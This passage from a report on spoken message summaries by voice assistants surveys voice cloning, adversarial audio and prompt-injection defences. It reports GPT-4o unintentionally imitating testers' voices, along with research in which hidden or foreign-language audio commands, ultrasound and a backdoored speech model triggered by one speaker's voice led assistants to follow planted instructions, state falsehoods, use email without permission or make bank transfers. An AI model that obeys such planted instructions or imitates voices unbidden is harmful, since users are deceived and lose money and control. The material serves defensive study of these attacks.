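An assistant that read messages in the sender's own voice would combine the two problems, because the listener would hear a familiar voice say words that the model had written. The message readers described earlier use the assistant's voice, but the technology for copying a sender's voice exists. In June 2022, Amazon showed Alexa reading a story in the voice of a child's dead grandmother. Copying the voice took less than a minute of recordings, and Amazon did not announce a release date.

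Google's Pixel 10 phones, introduced in August 2025, can translate a phone call live and speak the result in a voice that resembles the caller's. If the translation is wrong, the listener hears a voice like the caller's say something the caller did not. The caller is still on the line and can clear up the confusion, which the author of a summarized message cannot do.

A cloned voice may not carry over the trust that people have in its owner. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) had a virtual character speak once in a cloned familiar voice and once in a cloned unfamiliar one. The familiar voice was a lecturer's for 17 of the lecturer's students, and a social media creator's for 65 online participants who followed that creator. Participants rated the real person first, so the researchers could check whether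 the familiar voice brought ratings of the character closer to ratings of that person.

In the larger study, the familiar voice had no significant effect on trust, likability or competence. It brought ratings of extraversion slightly closer, but this may be chance, because the researchers tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants often noticed that the clone differed from the real voice, and many complained about the character's stiff face. The character also recited trivia. A good clone without a face, delivering a plausible message from a friend, might have a stronger effect.

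A model can also imitate a voice without being asked. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, a model that could produce speech directly, OpenAI disclosed that the model had on rare occasions switched to a voice resembling the user's during testing. In one recording, it suddenly exclaimed "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's.

This can happen because the model generates sound that continues from the user's speech, much as a text model continues a text. An assistant that writes its answer as text and then sends it to a synthesizer with a fixed voice does not have this weakness. OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to a few approved voices and added a second program that compared the output with the chosen voice and ended the conversation if they differed. In OpenAI's internal tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false.

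OpenAI still described unintended imitation as a weakness of the model, one that the second program contained but did not remove. The company has since released several generations of newer models, and the 2024 tests cannot show how often those models would imitate a user without such a check. Hearing an imitation of their own voice would probably startle users more than deceive them. In a car with several passengers, or on a speaker shared by a family, the model might copy someone the listener trusts. The check on GPT-4o's output was designed to catch a change of voice, so it would not have stopped the assistant from announcing a false message in its usual voice.

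## Laboratory attacks through sound

Sound can mislead an assistant as input, as well as carry errors in its output, as it did when GPT-4o imitated its testers. For more than a decade, researchers have been making recordings that people hear as noise, music or ordinary speech but that a machine recognizes as a command. *Adversarial audio* is sound that someone has altered so that a machine interprets it differently from a person.

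### How one recording carries two meanings

Speech recognition software uses only part of the information in a recording. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) explains that a typical program cuts the sound into very short slices, reduces each slice to a description of its dominant frequencies, and predicts the words that best fit those descriptions. People also rely on details that this process discards, so if someone removes those details, the program may still recognize the words where a listener hears only noise.

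The prediction step can also go wrong by itself. A model learns from examples which sounds belong to which words, and it combines many measurements to make each prediction. Changes too faint for a person to notice can therefore add up to a different transcript. Some microphones also respond to ultrasound, so an assistant can pick up sounds that people cannot hear.

### From distorted speech to a speaker that obeyed itself

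Carlini and colleagues played clear and distorted versions of three commands to two smartphones from about three metres away, in a conference room with background noise. They had made the distorted versions without knowing how Google's recognition software worked internally. The phones recognised 85% of the clear commands and 60% of the distorted ones. Online workers then transcribed the same recordings.

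| Command | Phones, clear | Phones, distorted | People, clear | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the assistant | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Switch on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call the emergency number | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The distortion worked as an attacker would want only for the wake phrase. People understood the distorted emergency call far better than the phones did. The workers could replay the clips and earned a bonus for correct answers, so someone who heard a distorted command once would probably understand less. In another experiment, the researchers used full knowledge of a speech recognition program to make commands that people could not understand at all.

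The phones tested stopped recognizing speech from more than 3.5 metres away. But an attacker doesn't have to be in the room, because the command could be hidden in the audio of a popular online video.

*DolphinAttack* (2017) reports voice commands sent as ultrasound, which people could not hear. The microphone's electronics turned the ultrasound into a signal that the software recognized as speech. The researchers tested seven recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, on 16 types of device. The commands started FaceTime calls on iPhones, played music on an Amazon Echo, and manipulated an Audi's navigation system. The attack worked from at most about 175 centimetres away, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023).

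Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered existing recordings instead of creating new sounds. For each of 100 speech recordings, they chose ten different phrases and made Mozilla's DeepSpeech program transcribe the recording as each one, succeeding every time. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. They also made the program transcribe music as speech and leave speech out of the transcript. Leaving speech out took even less distortion, and someone relying on a summary of such a recording would not know that words were missing.

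The attack required complete access to the program, and it failed when a loudspeaker played the recording to a microphone. With more added noise, the recordings could survive MP3 compression. A year later, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) confirmed in a listening test that people effectively could not hear the changes made to the recordings. It also made progress towards attacks through the air, with changes that still worked after software simulated the distortions of a real room.

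*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) describes a much simpler method, in which an Amazon Echo obeyed commands in a recording it was playing through its own loudspeaker. The attacker had to connect another device to the Echo by Bluetooth or get the user to open a malicious radio app. Using a bug that kept the Echo from lowering its volume, the researchers switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, changed a calendar in 8 of 9 and bought items in all 5. The recording could also answer "yes" when the Echo asked for confirmation.

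All of this worked with ordinary synthetic speech. The researchers also tried adversarial audio hidden in songs, but at most 2% of the samples in any test made the Echo carry out a complete command. However, when they tested the plain speech commands in three households, everyone in the same room as the Echo heard them. Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity and was working on fixes in November 2021, so the attack may well no longer work.

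### Models that take in sound directly

The older attacks tried to produce a particular transcript or trigger a fixed command. When a model takes in sound directly, a recording and the user's instructions are part of the same input, just as an email and a request to summarize it are.

The experiment closest to summarizing a voice note appears in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers altered only the recording that a user asked about, without knowing what the user would ask. They had access to the inner workings of 13 models. The attack made models refuse ordinary requests, state false information, or use tools such as email without permission. It succeeded in 79 to 96% of trials on average, depending on the goal.

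The same recordings caused commercial services to give false information, in 83% of trials on one from Microsoft and in 55% and 37% on two from Mistral. However, these services used models closely related to the ones the researchers had made the recordings for, so the results are much weaker evidence about Gemini or Siri.

The attack also worked less often in longer recordings. On the smallest model, one type of attack succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute recording but only 58% of the time in a ten-minute recording, when the altered passage stayed the same length. Although the paper's title uses the word "imperceptible", the researchers relied on acoustic measurements and did not ask anyone to listen for the changes. They also did not test the attack on real phones or smart speakers.

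An attacker without access to a model's inner workings can instead add commands to the audio of a user's request. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed hidden or hard-to-understand commands into recordings of ordinary requests and gave them to 11 models with simulated tools. On average, the models followed the attacker's command 49% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so most often (69%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often (27%).

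Flash-Lite was not necessarily safer. Even without an attack, it carried out only 42% of users' requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have missed many of the attacker's commands too. The type of attack mattered even more than the model. Whispered commands worked 6% of the time and commands in a foreign language 72%. Anyone nearby can hear foreign speech, but a user who doesn't speak the language may take it for someone else's conversation.

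Plain speech can also mislead a model without giving it any command, just as the newsletter with the wrong meeting date does in text. For *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), Seth, Kumar and colleagues added synthetic speech to recordings to describe events that had not happened. They also asked questions that presupposed sounds that were not there. Across both methods, the attacks succeeded 95% of the time on Audio Flamingo 3 and 80% on Gemini 3 Pro. These combined rates do not show how often the false speech alone was enough.

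### Rooms, distance and compression

Adversarial audio that works when given to a model as a file may fail when played aloud in a room. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues played adversarial noise from a laptop, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, a model they had full access to. Noise designed only for direct input never worked this way, but noise designed to withstand the distortions of playback and recording worked in all ten trials, even when they told the model to ignore background noise.

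Compressing the phone recording with a neural network, or changing its sampling rate, stopped the attack completely. Full-strength noise reduction also stopped it, but weaker settings had no effect. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about these measures could prepare for them. The researchers counted a trial as successful when the chosen phrase appeared in the model's output, so they did not test the wake-word detector or the security checks of a finished assistant.

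Liu and colleagues also took their main figures from digitally mixed sound. In their physical tests, attacks generally succeeded less often as distance increased, and inaudible commands lost effectiveness faster than audible ones. Foreign speech still worked in some cases at two to five metres. They also report successful attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, in a study with volunteers.

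*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and concludes that some attacks survive compression that discards part of the sound, but that success in physical settings "remains inconsistent". It also finds few tests of complete assistants. This suggests that attacks through the air are possible under favourable conditions, but that nobody can yet say how often they would work in ordinary homes or cars.

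### Which ear the attacker deceives

These attacks corrupt the assistant's audio input, but the central risk of spoken summaries lies in what the assistant tells the user. When the assistant told the driver that Ines wanted the invoice paid into a new account, its microphone had worked correctly and every message had reached it intact. The model introduced the error when it wrote the summary, so a better microphone or an ultrasound filter would not have prevented it.

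Both problems arise when the assistant summarizes a recording. A voice note, a voicemail or the sound of a video can come from a stranger, just like an email. The recording is then an untrusted source, whether a separate program transcribes it or the model processes the sound directly.

An attacker may not need adversarial audio to manipulate such a summary. Chen and colleagues disguised their changes because a user might listen to the recording, but people often ask for a summary to avoid listening. The caller could speak a lie or an instruction in plain words, and the user would hear only the assistant's version.

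The disguise helps the attacker when a suspicious user plays the original message. A user who heard an instruction to the assistant in the middle of a voicemail would know that something was wrong. If the adversarial audio is well made, they would hear an innocent message and might conclude that the assistant had made a mistake, or trust their memory of the summary instead. Invisible text in an email deceives a reader in much the same way, as in Figueroa's false security alert.

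An attacker can also tamper with the software that transcribes a recording. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes speech models altered to insert an instruction whenever a particular person spoke, in this case the actor Judi Dench. Four AI agents that read transcripts from one of these models made harmful bank transfers, with average attack success rates between 49% and 95%. If such a model transcribed a voice note from Ines, the inserted instruction would appear under her name, although she had never said it. This would be contact impersonation without any change to her recording. However, it requires a compromised model, which is much harder to arrange than a false message.

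Assistants may also overhear each other. For example, a phone might read aloud a stranger's message that contains a command for a nearby smart speaker. Esposito and colleagues found that the Echo paused audio inside an app's reply when it detected its own wake word, which usually cut off the command. A smart speaker from another company could not pause the phone's audio this way. The risk is greater when an assistant reads messages word for word, because a summary would probably reword the message and lose the exact command.

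An open microphone creates a similar problem when the assistant asks for confirmation. If the assistant accepts any voice, a passenger, a radio or another device could answer "yes" to a question meant for the driver. Wang and colleagues point out that recognizing speech does not establish who spoke, whether they were addressing the assistant, or whether they had the authority to make the request.

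Checking for a second voice is difficult around other people. Liu and colleagues built a filter that blocks commands that seem to come from someone other than the main speaker. It wrongly blocked no more than 1.5% of harmless requests against the background noise of a station, a street, a bus or a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting. It would also help little with voice notes, where the speaker is supposed to be someone other than the user.

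This research adds only a little to the case against spoken summaries, because an attacker who wants the assistant to say something false can send a text message instead. That doesn't require a loudspeaker near the victim, knowledge of the model's inner workings or favorable room acoustics. SafeBreach's notification attack worked on a product in everyday use, while most of the recent audio results come from models tested outside any product.

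The research matters more for how makers treat recordings. An assistant that guards against instructions in emails but treats all speech as coming from its user would be easy to attack through a recording. None of the recent experiments described here sent an altered voice note through a messaging app to an assistant that then summarized it aloud. Such a test would be more informative about this risk than another high success rate on a file fed directly to a model.

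## Evidence on protective measures

Developers can intervene before the model reads a message, while the system processes it, when the assistant speaks, and before it acts. Researchers have tested the first two kinds of intervention far more than the last two, usually by counting how often an AI agent takes a harmful action. Those counts are less informative about false statements in a summary.

### Filtering text before the model reads it

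Software can remove any text that the user would not see. This would probably have stopped Figueroa's false security alert, which depended on invisible text in an email. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested the measure on 6,200 pages resembling social media posts. Without protection, models followed planted instructions in 24.9% of queries. Cleaning the pages' code reduced this to 13.1%. When the researchers also removed invisible characters and required the model to cite a passage for every sentence of its answer, the rate fell to 4.7%.

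Cleaning added only about 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of one second. Together, cleaning and the removal of invisible characters lowered the share of questions that models could answer by about two percentage points. But cleaning had little effect on instructions hidden in accessibility labels, which makers can't simply delete because blind users need them. With every measure in place, 49% of the attacks that still succeeded used plainly visible text.

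Assistant makers use classifiers to catch visible planted text. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that screen emails and files for Gemini. The Hacker News reported that Google also addressed the notification attack with better classifiers. When a classifier flags text, Gemini may leave out the suspicious part or refuse to summarize at all. Google's example of a refusal is a yellow banner with a "Learn more" link, which is no use to someone who is driving, and the company describes no spoken equivalent.

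Google also publishes no detection rates. Gavish writes that the company simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without a defence, but gives no results. Outside researchers have therefore tested filters that anyone can download.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, evaluated fifteen filters. To obtain text that was certainly harmless, Liu replayed the correct solutions to simulated tasks and collected the records an assistant would read. At standard settings, the share of these records flagged ranged from none to over 90%, depending on the filter. One filter, PIGuard, flagged a message confirming that a password had been updated. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless records in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Because most tasks involve several records, this would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

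False positives compound in the same way across an inbox. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, and the assistant refuses to summarize whenever it flags one, the assistant will refuse about 18% of requests to summarize 20 harmless emails. Leaving out only the flagged email avoids the refusal, but the summary may then omit something important, such as Ines's request that the driver wait for her call.

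Liu then set each filter to flag 1% of harmless text and measured how many attacks it caught. The best of the filters designed for AI agents caught 82%, 100% and 38% of the attacks in three sets. PIGuard caught 95% in the set whose format matched its training data, but only 2% in AgentDojo. A filter's good score on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

*LongPIBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its email-summarizing task, the false-alarm rates of nine filters ranged from 0% to 100%. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which had raised almost no false alarms in Liu's simulated tasks, flagged 95% of the harmless inputs. An assistant's maker would have to test a filter on the messages its own users receive, which outsiders cannot easily do.

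Most of the filters were also poor at detecting planted requests for something unrelated but harmless, such as the penguin fact in the gardening newsletter. Apart from PIGuard, which had been trained on similar material, none caught more than 39% of these cases. This weakness matters for summaries because such requests change what the assistant says, even though they don't make it send money or delete a file.

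Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, but real attackers can adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences, including filters. With one small model, the average success rate of the strongest attack on each defence rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacker could observe the results and revise the text. Attackers who can't hear the assistant's answer on a stranger's phone can still practise on their own.

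Even a perfect filter for planted instructions would let through a plain lie, such as a false claim that the supplier has changed banks.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Makers can also train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. *SecPO* (2026) reports a training method that cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 89.1% to 12.3%, with almost no change in the model's performance on ordinary tasks. About one attack in eight still succeeded when the attacker had up to 800 attempts.

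A more cautious approach is to stop the untrusted text from reaching the model that makes decisions. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the main model sees the user's request and decides what information it needs. Before fetching anything, it writes a form with named fields, such as a colleague's name and email address. A separate copy of the model reads the untrusted text and fills in the form. Ordinary software checks that the completed form has a valid format and passes it to the main model, which never sees the original text.

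CaMeL, an earlier design, also tracks the source of data through to the actions that use it. Its planning model turns the user's request into a small program. As the program runs, the system records where each piece of data came from and checks that record against fixed rules before sending an email or making a payment. If an account number came from a stranger's message, the system would still have that source on record when it checked a bank transfer to that account.

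Wen and colleagues compared both designs on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In November, *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of combining several defences on a sample of AgentDojo tasks, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Tested by | Protection | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | None | 64% | 31% |
| Wen and colleagues | CaMeL | 30% | 0% |
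| Wen and colleagues | AgentSys | 64% | 0.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | None | 80% | 13% |
| Chen and colleagues | CaMeL | 30% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Two simple defences | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four defences | 5% | 0% |

One of the two simple defences marked where outside text began and ended, and the other limited which tools the model could use. No attack succeeded against the combination of four defences, but the model completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks with them in place, so much of the apparent security came from the model doing almost nothing. When Chen and colleagues wrote new attacks for each combination, 8% succeeded against each.

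Most of the task failures occurred because the defences interfered with one another. In one case, the assistant had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence added marker characters to the title. A second, which removes anything that resembles a command, then deleted "Help", so the assistant wrote only "me".

Removing commands would be especially harmful in personal messages, which are full of legitimate requests. The most important sentence Ines wrote, "Wait for my call before you pay", is a command. Wen and colleagues saw a similar drawback when they cleaned all outside text instead of only text that had led to a suspicious action. Attacks succeeded less often, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 64% to 51%.

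Some combinations of defences are also too slow for conversation. Chen and colleagues' assistant took an average of 15 seconds per task without protection and 23 seconds with the two simple defences. With a different pair, which checked each action and cleaned the incoming text, it took more than 15 minutes.

Other systems leave the model unchanged and check only its actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports that a monitor that used information about where data came from cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 0.79%, while the share of harmless tasks completed stayed at 72.6%. The test replayed recorded runs, so it could not show how an assistant would proceed after the monitor blocked an action. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), rules enforced outside the model cut the attack success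 rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around the rules was no more successful, but the evaluation tried only one such attack.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that runs in the operating system and was built for agents that run commands on Linux computers. It stopped between 61% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and kept 97 to 98% of harmless tasks working. The defence checks for actions the user did not ask for, such as opening a private file. It would probably miss a false sentence spoken by a voice assistant, because speaking is what the user asked the assistant to do.

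*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL checks the provenance of data that goes into tools but does not inspect what the assistant tells the user, so a summary could pass a planted instruction on to a person. The forms in AgentSys have a related gap. A field for a date or an amount leaves little room for manipulation, but a summary field has to accept free text, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge may still contain words the attacker controls.

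The provenance that systems like CaMeL record would also be useful for summaries if the assistant used it to tell the listener who wrote what.

### Saying who wrote what

The most direct protection against contact impersonation is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, add the sender's name. The chat app supplies the name with each message, so the software can put "From Ines" before the model's summary of her message.

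Stating the sender before each summary works only if the model summarizes each message separately. If it receives all three notifications at once, it can still put the stranger's claim about the bank account in the summary that follows Ines's name. With separate summaries, the driver in the earlier example might hear: "From your bank's app: hotel payment of 84 euros. Check it in the app if you don't recognize it. From Ines: the invoice is approved, but wait for her call before you pay. From a number that isn't in your contacts: the supplier has a new bank account."

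This takes about 20 seconds, twice as long as the faulty version. It also rules out summaries that combine several people's messages, such as a single answer about when the football match starts. The assistant could name everyone whose messages it used in such a summary, but the listener would no longer know who had said which part.

Models are unreliable at naming their own sources. In *OmniTrace* (2026), researchers asked models to cite a source after each sentence. One of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, gave at least one valid source in 82% of its answers about documents but in only 38% of its answers about recordings. Among the answers about recordings, 120 contained a time reference, and 32 of those repeated the example from the researchers' instructions. Even a valid reference may not support the sentence it follows. Biswas and Lin note that the same assistant can make a claim, name an authority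 for it and describe the evidence. They distinguish naming a source from having evidence.

Some chat apps let senders choose their own names. If a stranger calls himself Ines, the assistant will introduce his message with the name the app supplies and still mislead the user, so it should compare the number or address with the user's contacts and say if it is new. The sender could also imitate the introduction inside the message, much as Zhang and colleagues imitated Google Assistant's announcements. A tone before each real introduction would help only if no message or app could produce it.

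Siri and Android Auto already announce senders when they read messages aloud, but fixed attribution in summaries has not yet been tested with listeners. None of the studies described so far compared summaries that name senders this way with summaries in which the model chooses the names.

The user can also ask for the original wording. Reading a message verbatim needs no new technology and removes the model's errors, but users will usually ask for it only if they already doubt the summary. The assistant could instead read out in full any short message that mentions a payment, a password or a change of plan. This would take a few more seconds in most cases, and it would preserve the clumsy grammar and strange requests for secrecy that help some people recognize fraud. This proposal hasn't been tested with listeners either.

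Makers could use a second voice for quoted text. The best evidence for this comes from Major and colleagues, whose participants confused other companies' Alexa apps with Alexa itself. The researchers attribute part of the confusion to the shared voice. They also note that the light on an Echo shows the state of the device but not which app is speaking. They did not test a second voice. The experts surveyed by Seymour and colleagues favoured distinct voices for consent requests, but the survey did not measure the effect of using them. Sturman's experiment suggests that listeners can learn to hear where a well-marked quotation begins and ends.

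If the assistant reads Ines's exact words in a second voice, the listener can hear where the quotation begins and ends. But if it uses that voice for its own summary of her message, the listener will probably mistake the summary for her words. The assistant should therefore use the second voice only for verbatim passages, and its maker would have to enforce this in software, because a model that can switch voices can also do so in the wrong place.

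### Warning sounds and false alarms

An assistant that finds something suspicious in a message needs a way to warn the listener. In *The Sounds of Cyber Threats*, Siami Namin, Jones and colleagues (2016) investigated whether sounds could do this without adding speech. Five blind people listened to nine everyday sounds played over a screen reader's voice and said which online threat each sound might represent.

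Four of the five participants connected the sound of a fishing reel with phishing. Nobody made that connection for breaking glass or a creaking door, which the researchers had chosen to suggest burglary. Three recognized a siren as a warning about malicious advertising. When participants heard the sounds again after learning what they meant, only two remembered the fishing reel and three remembered the breaking glass.

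Siami Namin and colleagues conclude that people can understand some warning sounds without training. But the study had only five participants, so one person changes a result by 20 percentage points, and the fishing reel sound depends on an English pun. The participants were also in a test and expecting warnings. The researchers did not measure whether the sounds make anyone safer. In a later experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who heard a bell noticed more warnings but did not clearly judge emails better.

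How people respond to a warning also depends on how often such warnings are correct. Suppose two of 1,000 messages are hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter will raise about 1.8 true alerts and 10 false ones, so about 15% of its alerts are true. If the assistant takes five seconds to speak each alert, the listener spends about a minute listening to them.

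| Filter, for 1,000 messages with two hostile ones | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Listening time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% | 1 minute |
| Catches 38%, wrongly flags 1% | 0.8 | 10 | 7% | 54 seconds |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.8 | 1 | 64% | 14 seconds |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 30% | 1.8 | 299 | 0.6% | 25 minutes |

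The second row uses the lowest of the three detection rates for Liu's best agent-oriented filter, and the last row uses a false-alarm rate close to PIGuard's on AgentDojo. Hostile messages may also be much rarer than two in 1,000. If only one in 10,000 is hostile, fewer than 1% of the first filter's alerts will be for hostile messages.

Overall accuracy hides this problem, because a program that never raised an alert would be right about 998 of the 1,000 messages. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about a public contest to attack an email assistant, in which fewer than 1% of the attempts fully succeeded. It is hard to catch the few real cases in such data without raising many false alarms, even though high accuracy is easy to reach.

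Alerts take up only a minute per 1,000 messages. Their effect on attention is a bigger problem, because the listener hears five or six false alerts for every true one and may soon stop paying attention, as some of Sharevski and Zeidieh's participants did with Gmail's warnings. Other listeners may believe a false alert and distrust a legitimate message. Listeners also have to wait for an alert to finish, possibly while merging into traffic, whereas readers can skip a banner instantly.

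The assistant could speak fewer alerts by reserving them for messages that ask for money, secrets or access. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 messages make such requests, including both hostile ones. The same filter would raise 1.8 true alerts and about 0.5 false ones, so nearly 80% of the alerts would be true. However, the assistant would not warn users about other deceptions, such as a false change to a meeting. It would also need a reliable way to recognize the 50 messages.

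An alert should also identify the sender and what the assistant left out, since people in Gurney and colleagues' experiments took omissions seriously when told about them. Unlike the sound of a fishing reel, an alert such as "I left out part of a message from a new number" gives users something to look up later.

### Disclosing that a voice is synthetic

People cannot reliably recognize synthetic voices by ear, as *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes, so some proposals would have every such voice identify itself, for example with a tone or a short announcement. This could help someone who receives a call in a relative's cloned voice, provided the fraudster's software includes the identifier. It would add little to an assistant's spoken summary, because the listener already knows that a machine is speaking.

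The European Union's AI Act contains a similar mismatch. Under Article 50, companies must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Makers of systems that generate synthetic audio must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. An assistant could meet both requirements while announcing a fake message from Ines, because neither the disclosure nor the mark would identify who wrote the words.

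A third duty in the same article covers deepfakes, which include generated audio that resembles a real person and could pass as authentic. If an assistant read out messages in a copy of the sender's voice, whoever used the system might have to disclose that the audio was artificial. A listener told only this might still believe that the sender had written every word.

The Act set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks that software can detect. As of December 2026, the deadline for older assistants therefore depends on how the EU amended the Act. The change would make little difference to listeners, since these marks need not be audible.

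### Confirmation before an action

If a false statement gets past every earlier measure, the assistant can still ask the user before acting on it. In an example from Google's 2025 account of its defences, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it has found and asks the user to confirm. Gavish explains that fixed rules in a central "Policy Engine" govern such confirmations. Planted text therefore can't simply persuade the model to skip the question, although Yair found a way to make the user's answer approve something else.

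A user's "yes" is meaningful only if the question includes the facts they need to decide. "Shall I pay it now?" takes two seconds to say but leaves out everything a driver needs to know. A better question would be, "Pay the supplier's invoice to a new account? The account number came in a message from a number that isn't in your contacts." This takes about nine seconds, but it gives the driver a reason to refuse even if they believed the faulty summary.

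The assistant can ask this question only if it has recorded where the account number came from. CaMeL and similar systems do this, so provenance tracking may help the user more here than in the summary. Ordinary software should write the question from the recorded data, because planted text may influence a question written by the model just as it influenced the summary.

Someone who approves several harmless requests a day, each with a nine-second explanation, will soon start answering before the assistant has finished. Makers could limit the full explanation to actions that are hard to undo or that use details from an unfamiliar sender. A driver who asks for directions to a hotel they booked last month would then hear only the street and town.

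For a large payment, the assistant could move the confirmation to a screen, where the user can read the account number and open the original message. A driver can't do this safely, so the assistant would have to hold the payment until the car is parked. That delay is acceptable for an invoice, and in the example it also gives Ines time to call. Directions, or a message that someone is running late, would be useless after such a delay.

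A screen helps blind users only if their screen reader can speak its contents, and in Akanda and colleagues' tests, screen readers could not always speak the login codes. A confirmation that works well for sighted users could therefore lock blind users out of their payments or force them to ask someone for help, which creates another risk. Blind users need the same details in a form they can navigate by ear, with the option to hear the account number digit by digit.

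Makers of voice assistants have not published tests of how well drivers or blind users understand requests to approve an action. A useful test would include requests in which the action is correct but the source is wrong, and would count how many people refuse them. It should also count how many people refuse legitimate requests, because users who reject everything block the actions they want along with the attacks.
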